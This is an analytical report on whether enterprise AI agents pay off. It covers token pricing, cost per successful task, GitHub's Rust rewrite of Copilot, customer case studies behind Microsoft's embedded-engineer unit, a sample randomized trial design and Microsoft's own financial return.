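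Part of the difficulty is technical. Companies built their financial controls around cloud services such as rented servers, and SiliconANGLE's *The next frontier for FOCUS* (2026) reports that those billing frameworks do not suit token-based consumption. A server usually belongs to a known department, but a token bill may combine a useful customer-service agent and an abandoned experiment in one total. Unless the finance department can separate the two, it can't calculate the return on either. *FinOps X 2026 Day 1 Keynote* (Nhem, 2026) reports that the FinOps Foundation announced plans for a Tokenomics Foundation, in which suppliers and users of tokens would agree on open standards for AI billing.

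Microsoft's tools had similar gaps when it published its post on agent costs. Foundry could report costs by model but not yet by agent or session. Microsoft had not yet added spending limits to Foundry, and customers who wanted hard token limits had to put a separate Microsoft product in front of it.

### Why cheaper tokens can bring bigger bills

In March, Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2030 suppliers would pay over 90% less than in 2025 to run an AI model with one trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). But Gartner does not expect customers' bills to fall, because agents need far more tokens per task than chatbots, total use can grow faster than prices fall, and suppliers won't pass on all of their savings.

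In August, Gartner (2026) predicted that the cost of running an AI model for each agentic workflow would increase more than fivefold through 2028. It calls this the "Inference Paradox", where inference means running a trained model. A task given to a reasoning agent costs the supplier at least five times as much as a basic chatbot exchange.

The arithmetic is simple:

change in the bill = change in price per token × change in tokens used

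A 90% fall in token prices leaves a company's bill unchanged if it uses 10 times as many tokens. According to figures from the consultancy Bain, cited by Rogelberg, the cost of tokens halved between December 2024 and December 2025, but consumption grew by 450%, to 5.5 times its earlier level, which implies a bill 2.75 times as large. The bank Goldman Sachs expects agents to increase token use 24-fold by 2030, according to Angelo. Even if suppliers passed on the whole 90% saving that Gartner predicts, spending would be 2.4 times as high.

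Evidence from inside Microsoft is consistent with this. Caldwell and U write that, in GitHub Copilot's data, each new generation of models tends to use more tokens per task than the last.

Gartner's prediction is weak evidence about returns, however, because a company's ROI can rise along with its bill. The company may spend more on agents because they can now do work that was previously too expensive. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal. Factory owners burned more because coal had become useful for more things. A task done the same way as last year should still get cheaper. The danger is using an expensive agent for work that a chatbot or ordinary software already did well enough.

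### The $120,000 rewrite

GitHub appears to have got good value from one large AI bill. During 2026, it rewrote the software behind its Copilot agent in Rust, a programming language known for speed. The new version has more than 800,000 lines of code and took about three and a half months. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that Stephen Toub, the Microsoft engineer who led the work, put the bill at around $120,000 in tokens, plus three weeks of his own time. He estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

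Jovanović (2026) reports in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that Toub's colleagues reviewed the work and built the connections that let other programs use the new software. One engineer therefore did not do it all, contrary to the popular story, and the full cost was higher than $120,000 plus three weeks. No human read all 800,000 lines. In GitHub's tests, the standard form of the new version ran 3 to 6 times as fast as the old version, and an optional form that runs inside another program ran 6 to 21 times as fast.

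*Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) states in its summary that a rewrite this size "wasn't affordable before agents". If GitHub would never have paid a team to do it, it did not save a team's salaries, which would come to $1 million for, say, five engineers working for a year at $200,000 each. Its benefit is whatever the faster software is worth, for example in lower running costs or in customers who stay, and the speed tests don't measure that. The project could still have an excellent return, since $120,000 is a small sum for a product as large as Copilot.

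The job also suited agents unusually well. Engineer's Codex points out that in a rewrite, the old program serves as the specification, although agents tend to miss its hidden behaviour. GitHub replaced one component at a time and published 135 releases during the work, so it could catch problems early. Agents also moved the 535,000 lines of Bun, a set of tools for running JavaScript programs, to Rust in 11 days. Willison (2026) explains that Bun's existing tests could check whether the new version behaved like the old one. Most office work has no such tests. When an agent drafts a reply to a customer's complaint, there is no earlier correct reply to compare it with, so somebody has to judge each draft.

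### Cost per successful task

Neither the price of a token nor the price of an attempt shows whether an agent is cheap. A better measure is the cost of each success:

cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ success rate

In this example with invented prices, a frontier model costs $6 per attempt and succeeds 60% of the time, so each success costs $10. A cheaper model costs $1.20 per attempt and succeeds half the time, so each success costs $2.40. If a company routes 70% of its tasks to the cheaper model and the rest to the frontier model, the average cost per success is 0.7 × $2.40 + 0.3 × $10, or $4.68, which is less than half the $10 it would pay using the frontier model alone.

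This assumes that the company retries every failed task on the same model until it succeeds, and that every attempt is equally likely to succeed. The results from Bai and colleagues make that doubtful, because all eight models failed the same 100 of the 500 tasks. When a model can't do a task, retrying only adds to the bill. A company could instead send each failure from the cheaper model to the frontier model. If the frontier model still succeeds 60% of the time on those harder tasks, each task that starts on the cheaper model costs $1.20 + 0.5 × $10, or $6.20, and the overall average is $7.34. That is still less than $10, but the saving is half as large.

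The example also leaves out the cost of having someone check whether each attempt worked. The next table adds that cost to every attempt, including the failures, and goes back to retrying on the same model.

| Cost of checking one attempt | Frontier model, per success | Cheaper model, per success | Average with 70% routed to the cheaper model |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 (automatic tests) | $10.00 | $2.40 | $4.68 |
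| $5 (6 minutes at $50 an hour) | $18.33 | $12.40 | $14.18 |
| $22.80 (about 27 minutes) | $48.00 | $48.00 | $48.00 |
| $50 (one hour) | $93.33 | $102.40 | $99.68 |

The cheaper model fails more often, so it needs more checks per success. If each check takes longer than about 27 minutes, the extra labour outweighs the lower price and routing increases the total cost. At $5 a check, labour already makes up most of the cheaper model's cost. A company in that position would probably save more by speeding up checks than by negotiating token prices. Routing therefore saves the most in work such as programming, where tests can do much of the checking, and the least in work that an expensive specialist has to read closely.

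Cutting the cost of one part of a task can also raise the total cost. GitHub's *How we make AI coding more cost efficient without sacrificing task quality* describes a test of a utility that shortens command output before an agent reads it. The shortened output sometimes left out something the agent needed, so the agent ran the command again or reopened the full output. On average, tasks took longer and used more tokens with the utility than without it.

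### Can a seller of AI give neutral advice on using less?

Microsoft earns money when customers use more AI, but Althoff's engineers are supposed to help them spend less. On an earnings call in October 2026, Nadella rejected the idea that Microsoft benefits from waste. He said he did not want customers "token-maxxing", or running up AI use for its own sake, because "that doesn't serve anybody's purpose" (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*). He wanted customers to understand the subscription and usage charges and combine them in the way that benefits them most.

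This makes commercial sense. A customer that wastes money on agents may cancel them, as Microsoft did with most of its own Claude Code licences, while one that earns a return is likely to buy more. Microsoft has also made changes that reduce what customers pay. After GitHub Copilot moved to usage-based billing, Caldwell and U reported experiments in which the software loaded the full descriptions of tools only when the agent needed them. The median user's total token use fell by about 9 to 11% with two OpenAI models and by about 18% with Anthropic's. Nadella told investors that 90% of Copilot queries used a new automatic mode, which chooses among several models to balance quality, speed and cost.

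On the same call, however, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, named Frontier Company as one of the ways to teach customers about licences and consumption pricing. She wanted them to use their Copilot licences fully and to "understand when the consumption meter is delivering value to them". She was presenting the engineers to investors partly as a way to make customers comfortable with usage charges, which were growing quickly.

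On 1 December 2026, Microsoft switched on usage-based billing by default for eligible services under Copilot Business, its licence for organisations with up to 300 users. Customers who do nothing can now incur usage charges, up to a default limit of 4,000 credits per user per month. The resellers who manage these licences can set the limit to zero.

Microsoft's post on agent costs covers only how to do tasks efficiently on its platform, the subject on which the company's interests and the customer's are closest. Microsoft suggests four questions for managers to ask about AI spending, such as whether they are paying the right amount for each request, and says each has a concrete answer in Foundry. The advice to reduce unnecessary context and match models to tasks is sound, but the post doesn't explain when a customer should leave Foundry.

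A contract could reward the engineers for lower bills, but the reward would have to be large. If their advice cuts a customer's monthly bill from $100,000 to $60,000, and half of what Microsoft charges is profit, Microsoft loses $20,000 of profit a month. A payment of a fifth of the saving, or $8,000, would still leave Microsoft $12,000 worse off, unless the customer spends the rest of the saving on more Microsoft services or would otherwise have left. Microsoft would need half the saving to break even, and at that price the customer might do better to hire an adviser who doesn't sell tokens.

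## What customer case reports show about embedded engineers

Microsoft supports its case for embedded engineers with customer stories. It named LSEG, Land O'Lakes, Unilever and Novo Nordisk in the launch post, and later added BMW, McKesson, Northern Trust and Siemens on its page for the unit. It gives no financial figure or baseline (a measurement from before the project) for any of the eight. The customers' accounts and filings add useful detail, especially on LSEG, but they don't give a return either.

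### LSEG and Workspace AI Search

LSEG, which runs a stock exchange and sells financial data, built a tool called AI Search into Workspace with help from Microsoft's engineers. Users can ask it questions in plain English, such as how the profit margins of Apple and Samsung compare over the last four quarters, and check the answers through links to the sources. LSEG (2026) warns that the tool does not yet support exact dates and may give different answers to the same question.

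AI Search is a product for LSEG's customers, although Estrada and Herrera described the project as help for LSEG's own finance department. If it saves a bank's analyst an hour, the bank benefits. LSEG earns a return only if customers pay more for Workspace, buy more data or become less likely to cancel.

The launch post cited "early results" from this project. According to LSEG's *Trading Statement*, AI Search was still in pilot in April 2026, after three years of work with Microsoft on the underlying data. LSEG released it to all Workspace customers during July, so any results Althoff had on 2 July came almost entirely from the pilot. Microsoft's main example therefore included a pilot, although the company's slogan is "No pilots".

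LSEG's *Q2 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) reports that AI Search had 17,000 active users by 30 July. LSEG's *Data and analytics product strategy and monetisation transcript* reports that more than 350,000 people had moved to Workspace from an older product. About 5% of users had therefore taken up AI Search, a reasonable start for a tool that had been in general release for less than a month and that LSEG had not yet marketed widely. However, this figure measures use, which costs LSEG money.

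LSEG includes AI Search in the Workspace subscription up to a monthly limit and plans to charge for use above it. LSEG pays for the tokens and expects to recover the value through its annual price review. Until that review, each question within the limit adds to LSEG's costs without adding to its revenue. Heavy use could therefore reduce profit for a while, even if customers later agree to pay more.

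The accounts don't yet show whether they will. Revenue from Workflows, the business line that includes Workspace, grew by 2.8% in the first half of 2026, but that half ended the day before the July release began. The wider Data & Analytics division grew by 5.1% in the same period, according to LSEG's *Interim results for six months ended 30 June 2026* (2026), and by 5.2% in the third quarter. Most customers had probably not yet reached a price review, so the near-identical rates are not evidence of failure.

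In October, LSEG's *Q3 2026 Trading Update* (2026) reported that 95% of the company's top 200 customers were using its AI products, and that the company expected a growing contribution to revenue "over time". The 95% covers several products, and a bank with thousands of employees may count as a user even if only a few of them use one.

Even a clear rise in revenue would be hard to credit to Microsoft's engineers. A Microsoft manager quoted by LSEG called the joint products "massive co-engineering efforts", so LSEG's own staff did much of the work. LSEG's chief executive, David Schwimmer, told investors that engineers from LSEG, Microsoft and AWS were helping customers deploy AI. LSEG's product announcement, *Act with the same confidence at a new speed*, does not mention Microsoft's engineers.

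LSEG's *Engineering transformation and AI strategy transcript* reports that its 14,000 engineers were producing 11% more than 17,000 had in January of the previous year. That works out at about 35% more per engineer (1.11 × 17 ÷ 14). The baseline makes this much more informative than a count of users, but the figure doesn't isolate the effect of AI, because LSEG had also hired more capable people and moved almost all its code into a single system.

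### The other seven customers

Novo Nordisk's case comes closest to a before-and-after comparison of work by Microsoft's engineers. The drugmaker had gathered data from past clinical trials covering more than 200,000 patient-years (one patient-year is one patient followed for a year). Healthcare Digital's *Microsoft & Novo Nordisk* describes an agent, built with Microsoft's forward-deployed engineers, that writes and runs statistical analyses of these data. Questions that used to take weeks to answer now take minutes. Sid Prabhu, who leads the project, said the company might once have been able to pursue five to 10 strong ideas a quarter and could now evaluate more than 50.

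This is an estimate by the person in charge, and evaluating an idea takes less work than pursuing it. The financial value depends on what the company does with the ideas it evaluates. If Novo Nordisk can still afford to develop only five, it gains by choosing the best five from 50 instead of from 10. But testing more ideas also produces more flukes. At the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, 50 worthless ideas produce an average of 2.5 false positives, compared with 0.5 for 10. Biostatisticians sensibly check the agent's results before those results influence major decisions, but this takes up their time, which was already the scarce resource.

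Land O'Lakes and Microsoft built Oz, an AI assistant for agronomists, the specialists who advise farmers on crops. Microsoft (2025) reported that Oz was based on an 800-page guide to crop protection and was in beta testing in November 2025. Land O'Lakes published the same account and planned to give more agronomists access over the following year. Fortune's *Why Land O'Lakes is piloting a new AI tool called Oz* (2025) reported that the cooperative was watching farm yields, the time agronomists save in conversations with farmers, and pressure on the workforce. One in four retail agronomists leaves each year, so a tool that trains new ones faster could be valuable. At the time, these benefits were still only hoped for. Yields will be the hardest of the three measures to interpret, because good summer weather can raise them more than an assistant can.

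Althoff named Unilever without describing a project. Before the new unit existed, Microsoft described a gain in speed at Unilever, whose scientists can run thousands of simulated experiments in the time they would need for tens of laboratory tests. Unilever also works with Google Cloud on AI (Evans, 2026, *Google Cloud and Unilever Map the Future of AI-Powered Business*), so a rise in Unilever's profits would not be evidence for Microsoft in particular.

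The four customers on Microsoft's page appear only in short endorsements. McKesson's agent helps nurses appeal insurers' refusals to pay. It is expected to save time, but how many appeals succeed and how much money they recover would be more useful measures. Siemens says Microsoft's engineers improved Teamcenter Copilot, an assistant in the product-design software it sells, and that the assistant allows quicker and better-informed decisions. BMW's executive describes an aim, praising a "shared drive to turn AI into real business value".

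Northern Trust, a bank, comes closest to mentioning money. Its chief operating officer, Pete Cherecwich, said the engineers brought something to market that the bank "might have otherwise" given a lower priority, and that "speed to revenue is much faster". If so, the whole project could count as the engineers' contribution, because without them the bank would have done it much later or never. But the bank would also have expected a low-priority project to be worth less than the others. Cherecwich did not say how much revenue the project has brought in.

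| Customer | What the engineers helped build | Stated result | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSEG | AI search for finance professionals | 17,000 active users | Measured use |
| Novo Nordisk | Agent that analyses clinical trial data | Weeks cut to minutes, and over 50 ideas a quarter instead of 5 to 10 | Time and volume, estimated by staff |
| Land O'Lakes | Assistant for crop advisers | Higher yields, less time, easier training | Expected |
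| Unilever | Not described | "Measurable outcomes" | Microsoft's statement |
| McKesson | Agent for insurance appeals | Hours cut to minutes | Expected time, in nurses' opinion |
| Northern Trust | Not described | Faster route to market and revenue | Executive's opinion |
| Siemens | Improvements to a design assistant | Quicker, better-informed decisions | Executive's opinion |
| BMW | Not described | Joint work on complex problems | Executive's opinion |

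### Why success stories cannot give a success rate

Microsoft's general marketing contains more numbers. Microsoft reports that Air India's assistant handles 40,000 customer queries a day, 97% of them automatically, and that the research company NIQ cut the time it spends coding products by 90%. It concludes from these examples that "AI at scale delivers". Microsoft's review of its financial year adds the technology company Atos, which gave Copilot to 56,000 employees. The Atos figure is the size of a purchase, while the Air India figure is closer to a benefit. However, customers in the Alibaba trial were less satisfied with the chats that an agent finished alone.

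Microsoft's sales presentation *Becoming Frontier* advertises a 40% cut in customers' costs and a 30% rise in their employees' productivity. According to a footnote, the percentages come from public customer success stories, and Microsoft does not guarantee them.

These stories may all be true, but they are useless for estimating a customer's chances because Microsoft selects which ones to tell. Suppose its engineers carry out 200 projects. If 60% succeed, Microsoft has 120 successes to choose eight stories from. If only 5% succeed, it has 10, which is still enough. A reader who sees eight good stories can't tell which success rate is the real one.

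Selection also exaggerates the size of the benefit. Suppose AI had no effect on costs in any of the 200 projects, but costs rose or fell for other reasons, with a standard deviation of 10%. By chance alone, the eight departments with the best results would show an average saving of about 21%, and each could truthfully report that its costs fell after it adopted AI.

To give a real success rate, Microsoft would have to list every project when it starts, with its target and a date for measuring the result, then report on all of them, including those customers abandoned.

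### Do embedded engineers raise the odds?

Palantir has the longest record of embedding engineers. Shan Sinha, the former Microsoft employee, told Estrada and Herrera that the method was "clearly a huge contributor" to the value Palantir creates. The method was also expensive. In 2019 Palantir lost about $580 million on revenue of $743 million, and its average customer paid about $5.6 million. It first made an annual profit in 2023, two decades after its founding.

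Its customer count then grew from about 130 in 2019 to 711 in 2024, and its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, rose from 67% to 80% over the same period. This fits Althoff's argument for feeding engineers' lessons back into the product.

But Palantir's profit measures its own return, not its customers'. Customers who renew are presumably fairly satisfied, though some may stay because leaving would be too disruptive. Palantir is also a selected case, because Microsoft and its rivals don't want to copy companies that sent engineers to customers and went bankrupt.

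Better evidence on outside help comes from a trial that did not involve AI. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues randomly chose Indian textile plants to receive five months of free advice from an international consulting firm (*Does Management Matter?*, 2013). The consultants worked in the plants on tasks such as quality records, stock control and machine maintenance. The comparison plants received only a one-month diagnosis. Productivity at the plants with the full programme rose by 17% in the first year. Nine years after the experiment, these plants had dropped about half of the new practices but were still clearly ahead of the comparison plants.

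That is the strongest evidence that on-site help can have lasting effects. But it comes from only 17 firms, and many of the plants had lacked basic management routines, so they had a lot of room to improve. The consultants also had nothing further to sell, whereas Microsoft's engineers work for the company that will charge the customer for AI after they leave.

The research on AI is mixed. MIT NANDA's comparison favours outside partners, but the startups in the INSEAD trial gained a great deal without on-site engineers. Outside help can probably improve results, but the evidence does not settle whether a full engineering team improves them enough to justify its price.

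The rival programmes at AWS, OpenAI and Anthropic are too new to have a full year of results. Even once those results arrive, a customer such as LSEG, which uses engineers from two suppliers as well as its own, will struggle to tell which of them produced the return.

### Cost and reach

Engineers' fees are hardest to justify at small companies. Suppose five engineers, each costing $250,000 a year, spend three months with a customer, for a total of $312,500. In the earlier example of an office assistant, each employee saved time nominally worth about $3,670 a year. To cover the engineers in the first year, a company with 1,000 staff would have to realise about 8.5% of that saving, while one with 100 staff would have to realise 85%. Licences would be an additional cost.

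Microsoft also has too few people to help most businesses directly. If all 6,000 worked in teams of five, they could serve 1,200 customers at a time, or 4,800 a year in three-month projects. The true number would be lower, because some of the 6,000 sell or manage.

Microsoft replies that partners will extend the work to "all markets and segments". It has more than 500,000 partners, according to *Microsoft Puts $2.5B Into New 'Frontier' Division To Accelerate Enterprise AI* (Millward, 2026). In one example from Microsoft, a partner called Cloudforce set up its AI platform for a clinical research organisation in five weeks, with some of the money coming from Microsoft. This shows that a partner can work quickly, but not whether the organisation earned back the cost.

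Working through partners also weakens part of Althoff's argument, because an outside consultant is less likely to have a direct link to Microsoft's product teams. The 500,000 partners must also vary greatly in quality, so even good results from Microsoft's own engineers would be a poor predictor of the results a small manufacturer would get from a local partner.

The objection that customers will become dependent on Microsoft is also stronger for small companies than for large ones. LSEG uses engineers from both Microsoft and AWS, lets its own customers choose their AI models, and has about 14,000 engineers who can maintain or replace what outsiders build. A company with two IT staff needs outside help more than LSEG does, and would find it much harder to manage without the supplier afterwards.

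### A test one customer could run

A single customer with many sites doesn't have to wait for Microsoft to run a trial across its customers. The following example is invented.

A building supplies wholesaler has 24 branches, each handling 10,000 claims a year for returned or damaged goods. Each claim costs $50 in wages, outside contractors and mistaken refunds. Before signing a contract, the wholesaler and Microsoft agree to judge the project by the cost per claim. They count time saved as a reduction in wages only if the branch pays for fewer hours or moves someone into a job the company would otherwise have hired for.

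They record the cost for six months to get a baseline. Then they divide the branches at random into three groups of eight. In the first group, Microsoft's engineers redesign the claims process and install an agent. The second group gets a standard agent and training from the wholesaler's own staff, and the third waits. Later, the company extends whichever version works better to the remaining branches.

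| Group | Cost per claim before | Cost per claim after six months |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and engineers | $50 | $38 |
| Standard agent only | $50 | $44 |
| Waiting | $50 | $48 |

The engineers accounted for $6 of the $12 reduction in costs, and the standard agent accounted for another $4. The remaining $2 reduction also happened in the waiting branches, perhaps because suppliers had started to pack goods better. A success story would report the full $12, as a 24% fall in costs after the engineers arrived.

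Redesigning the process and extending it to every branch costs the wholesaler $1.07 million. Five engineers for six months cost $625,000 at the same rate as before. Employees who help with the redesign spend time worth $125,000, and extending the new process to the other 16 branches costs $20,000 per branch, or $320,000. The AI costs another $2 per claim in both versions, or $480,000 a year for all 24 branches.

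The last step is to measure again some months after the engineers leave. In the Indian plants, about half of the new practices eventually disappeared. If half of the engineers' $6 gain disappears here, the cost per claim rises from $38 to $41. The next table shows the first full year in which all 24 branches use the system, with savings measured against the waiting group.

| | Standard agent only | With engineers, gain lasts | With engineers, half their gain fades |
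|---|---|---|---|
| Saving per claim | $4 | $10 | $7 |
| Total saving | $960,000 | $2.4 million | $1.68 million |
| AI charges | $480,000 | $480,000 | $480,000 |
| Engineers, staff time and extension | $0 | $1.07 million | $1.07 million |
| Net gain | $480,000 | $850,000 | $130,000 |
| First-year ROI | 100% | 55% | 8% |

The standard agent has the highest ROI in every case because it costs so little. The engineers are still worth hiring if their work lasts, since the company ends the year $370,000 better off than with the agent alone. If half their gain fades, it ends the year $350,000 worse off. Even then, it would be ahead by the end of the second year, when it no longer pays for the engineers, with a total gain of $1.33 million compared with $960,000 for the agent alone. Measuring the gain on the day the engineers leave would not show whether it will last.

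If Microsoft absorbed the engineers' $625,000 cost, the wholesaler's first-year ROI would rise from 55% to 159% in the case where the gain lasts. The higher figure is the right one for the wholesaler's own decision, but anyone judging whether the method works has to include the $625,000, because Microsoft can't provide free engineers to every customer unless it recovers the cost later.

Eight branches per group is enough to detect a large effect but not a small one. If the change in cost per claim has a standard deviation of $4 across similar branches, the difference between two groups of eight has a standard error of $2. A gap of $6 would then be very unlikely to arise by chance. A gap of $3, the amount left if half the gain fades, would be compatible with a true effect from about −$1 to $7. To have an 80% chance of detecting a $3 effect, the wholesaler would need about 28 branches in each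 group, more than it has in total. Microsoft could get a larger sample by asking several customers with similar processes to run the same test and combining the results.

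## What Microsoft's accounts show about its own return

Microsoft also has to recover its own investment in AI, and its published accounts partly show how that is going. Its return is easy to confuse with its customers' return because the money customers spend on Copilot licences and tokens is revenue for Microsoft and a cost in the customers' ROI. Rising sales mean that customers are paying more for AI, but they don't show whether customers are getting more out of it.

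### Why Microsoft needed its customers to succeed

Microsoft's capital expenditure, mostly on data centres and chips, was $41 billion in the quarter that ended two days before the launch. That was 71% more than a year earlier, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft Earnings Up 18 Percent to $90 Billion*, and about 46 cents for every dollar of revenue. At that rate, Microsoft spends the equivalent of Frontier Company's $2.5 billion in less than six days.

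In April, Microsoft raised its capital expenditure plan for the year to $190 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft beats expectations but its guidance comes up light, disappointing investors* (2026). Its July forecast was lower, at about $175 billion, because of an accounting change. On its July earnings call, Microsoft (2026) said it now expects its buildings to last 25 years instead of 15, which moves many future leases into a category that does not count as capital expenditure.

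Microsoft's operating income rose 21% to more than $155 billion in the year to June. Accountants spread the cost of equipment over the years a company expects to use it, but the company pays for it upfront. If Microsoft pays $30,000 for a chip it expects to use for six years, its profit falls by $5,000 a year, but its cash falls by $30,000 at once. The strain therefore appears first in free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending. In the June quarter, Microsoft's operations brought in $55.4 billion and it paid $35.8 billion for property and equipment, leaving $19.6 billion. At the launch, Tolomia reported that free cash flow had been shrinking and that the shares had fallen more than 20% since January, their worst start to a year since 2000.

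Microsoft spent about two-thirds of its June-quarter capital budget on short-lived assets, mainly processors, which have only a few years to earn back their cost. When an analyst asked what would happen if the industry had built too much, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, replied that the company could buy chips more slowly. Buying more slowly would limit future losses but not recover the money already spent.

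In 2026, demand exceeded what Microsoft could supply, so it did not need Frontier Company to fill its data centres. It needed a wide range of customers who would still be paying in later years. Nadella told investors in October that selling a lot of capacity to four customers is "not a business as far as I'm concerned". On the same call, an analyst put OpenAI's share of Microsoft's revenue at 11%.

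Copilot was growing from a modest base. Microsoft had over 20 million paid Copilot seats in April, according to earningsbeat, and over 30 million by July. *Microsoft’s Frontier push aims to turn AI spending into measurable returns* (Estrada, 2026) still described Copilot as far from ubiquitous in business. Investors also worried that Anthropic and OpenAI would take customers from Microsoft's older software. Estrada asked whether Frontier Company would make the spending lead to lasting, profitable growth or "simply extend the payback period".

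### Engineers as a cost of winning customers

Lane Shelton, the adviser at Directions on Microsoft, expects usage charges to repay the cost of free deployment. That makes the free work a customer acquisition cost. Shelton told Foley that Microsoft "ran this exact play with Azure migrations" and that it worked very well, but Foley's article does not give the cost of the migration help or the revenue it brought in.

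Microsoft's accounts are consistent with this view, since consulting has not been a source of growth. In the March 2026 quarter, Microsoft reported revenue of $2.087 billion from enterprise and partner services, which covers consulting and paid technical support. This was 7% more than a year earlier, and Microsoft attributed the growth to support. Tolomia's growth figure of about 2.5% is too low. In a 2025 quarter, Microsoft reported a decline in Industry Solutions, its consulting business.

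The $2.5 billion for Frontier Company is about 30% of a year's services revenue, which is about $8.3 billion at the March quarter's rate. It is also about 20% more than that quarter's services revenue, but this comparison exaggerates the size of the commitment because it sets spending over an unstated period against three months of revenue.

Microsoft now calls this line Frontier and Support Services. Its revenue grew 4% in the September quarter, again because of support, and Microsoft expects growth in the low to mid single digits in the December quarter. If Microsoft planned to make its money from engineers' fees, it would probably forecast faster growth. However, most of the 6,000 came from existing teams, so Microsoft may be charging for many of them as it did before.

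Hood's comments in October are better evidence. Brad Reback, an analyst at the investment bank Stifel, said usage-based pricing had brought in a lot of revenue at GitHub. He asked whether office customers would follow quickly or it would take "a fair amount of effort to get those meters spinning". According to the *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Hood said this was "also why we've made the investment into the frontier company". The unit, along with changes in the sales teams, is meant to teach customers about both ways of paying. Hood expected the shift to be slower than among programmers.

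Reback had asked about Microsoft's revenue, so Hood's answer confirms that the engineers are partly a sales investment. But Microsoft recovers its money only if the people who approve the bills think enough projects are worthwhile.

### How much extra spending would repay $2.5 billion

To recover the announced sum, about $417,000 for each of the 6,000 people, Microsoft can count only its gross margin on what customers spend:

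extra customer spending needed = sum to recover ÷ gross margin

At an assumed gross margin of 60%, customers would have to spend about $4.2 billion more than they otherwise would, or roughly $694,000 for each member of the unit. Microsoft does not publish its margin on AI services, but its accounts give margins for broader product groups. The two segment figures in the table are gross profit divided by revenue for the March quarter.

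| What customers spend more on | Gross margin | Extra spending needed |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity and Business Processes (Microsoft 365, LinkedIn and business software) | 82% | $3.0 billion |
| Microsoft Cloud as a whole, September quarter | 66% | $3.8 billion |
| Assumed margin | 60% | $4.2 billion |
| Intelligent Cloud (mainly Azure and server software) | 56% | $4.4 billion |
| AI services with a much lower margin (invented) | 40% | $6.3 billion |

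A year earlier, Intelligent Cloud's margin was 61%. Microsoft attributes the fall in its overall cloud margin mainly to Azure's growing share of sales. Revenue from agents that use a lot of computing may therefore be less profitable than the 60% assumption implies, while a Copilot licence that an employee rarely uses is probably more profitable.

$4.2 billion is an achievable target for a company of Microsoft's size. It equals a year of Copilot licences for about 11.6 million people at the $30 a month from the earlier example, or about 3% of a year's Azure revenue at the September quarter's rate.

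Recovering the $2.5 billion from a small number of customers would require each to spend much more, though. Nadella told investors in July that Microsoft had tested the approach over the previous year, completing more than 330 projects for 164 customers. If Microsoft had to recover the money from those customers alone, each would need to spend about $25 million more. With 1,000 customers, that falls to about $4.2 million each.

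Microsoft has not disclosed several inputs, each of which could change the answer a great deal. It has not said how much of the money is new. If most of it would have gone to the same teams anyway, Microsoft has much less to recover. It also has not published what customers pay for the engineers. If those fees covered half the cost, the extra spending needed would fall to about $2.1 billion.

The hardest input to estimate is how much these customers would have spent without the engineers. If half of the new spending would have happened anyway, Microsoft would need $8.3 billion of it to recover its money. The capacity shortage reduces the gain further, because another customer could have bought the computing power that a Frontier customer uses. The Frontier customer's bill may grow by millions while Microsoft's total revenue barely changes. In that case, the unit pays off mainly in later years,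 if its customers stay after the shortage ends.

### The July job cuts

On 6 July, four days after the launch, Microsoft announced plans to cut about 4,800 jobs, roughly 2% of its workforce. Foley had expected the cuts to affect sales, consulting and the Xbox games business. In an update after the announcement, Foley wrote that most were in Xbox and commercial sales, but gave no number for consulting. It is not clear whether any of the cuts fell on the teams that supplied Frontier Company's staff. Separately, about 2,600 American employees accepted voluntary retirement, roughly 30% of the 8,750 who were eligible.

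The 6,000 figure is a poor measure of how much more help customers are getting, because Microsoft moved existing staff into the unit while cutting its sales force. The total number of people working with customers may have grown by far less than 6,000, or even fallen.

Sales showed some signs of trouble by October. Hood reported "weaker sales execution" in one of the older Microsoft 365 subscriptions and in products that Microsoft sells separately. Growth in paid Microsoft 365 seats for businesses slowed to 5%, from 6% in the previous quarter. Hood said Microsoft was still working out how to balance traditional per-seat selling with newer premium and usage-based products. A connection to the job cuts is plausible, but Hood did not make one, and the earnings calls contain no evidence for it. Microsoft's October cost forecast allowed for another voluntary exit offer to employees.

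### Results since the launch

The table compares the last quarter before the launch with the first one after it.

| Measure | June quarter | September quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $90.0 billion | $92.3 billion |
| Azure revenue, new definition | $29.42 billion | $33.17 billion |
| Azure growth on the year, new definition | 42% | 48% |
| Capital expenditure | $41.0 billion | $45.2 billion |
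| Free cash flow | $19.6 billion | $18.6 billion |
| Microsoft Cloud gross margin | 65% | 66% |
| Paid Copilot seats | Over 30 million | Not disclosed |

Microsoft's shares rose after both reports. S&P Global Market Intelligence (2026) attributed the July rise to faster Azure growth, strong profits and confidence that AI spending was paying off. In October, the shares rose by about 4% in after-hours trading (Wheatley, 2026). The July profits included a $3.2 billion gain on Microsoft's stake in Anthropic. That gain was larger than Frontier Company's whole budget and did not come from selling AI to customers.

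Azure's growth accelerated by six percentage points, from 42% in the June quarter to 48%, under the definition Microsoft adopted in September. According to Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft finally puts a dollar figure on Azure*, Microsoft removed GitHub's cloud services, its Security Copilot assistant and some healthcare products from the Azure figure that month. The 43% it first reported for the June quarter included those products, so it is not directly comparable with the 48%.

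Frontier Company is unlikely to have caused much of this. Azure's growth had been 39% to 40% in each of the three quarters to March, and it had already picked up before the launch. Hood gave other reasons for the September figure: Foundry's revenue had more than tripled in a year, engineers had found spare capacity in existing processors, and Microsoft had earned more revenue per token. While demand exceeds supply, Azure's growth also depends heavily on how quickly Microsoft can add capacity. Microsoft expects Azure to grow 49% to 50% in the December quarter.

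The number of Copilot customers using credits, the unit in which Microsoft bills extra usage, rose by more than 75% during the September quarter. This supports the idea that customers are getting used to usage charges, but the figure counts customers rather than credits or dollars, so a company that briefly tries one agent counts as much as one that runs thousands. Microsoft did not give the starting number, but it was probably small because Microsoft had added usage-based billing to Copilot Cowork only in July.

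On the October call, Hood confirmed that Microsoft had not updated its number of paid Copilot seats. The company instead reported that daily users had risen by nearly 50% in a quarter. Daily use is arguably the more useful figure, since customers also pay for idle licences, but outsiders cannot calculate the share of licences in use without both numbers.

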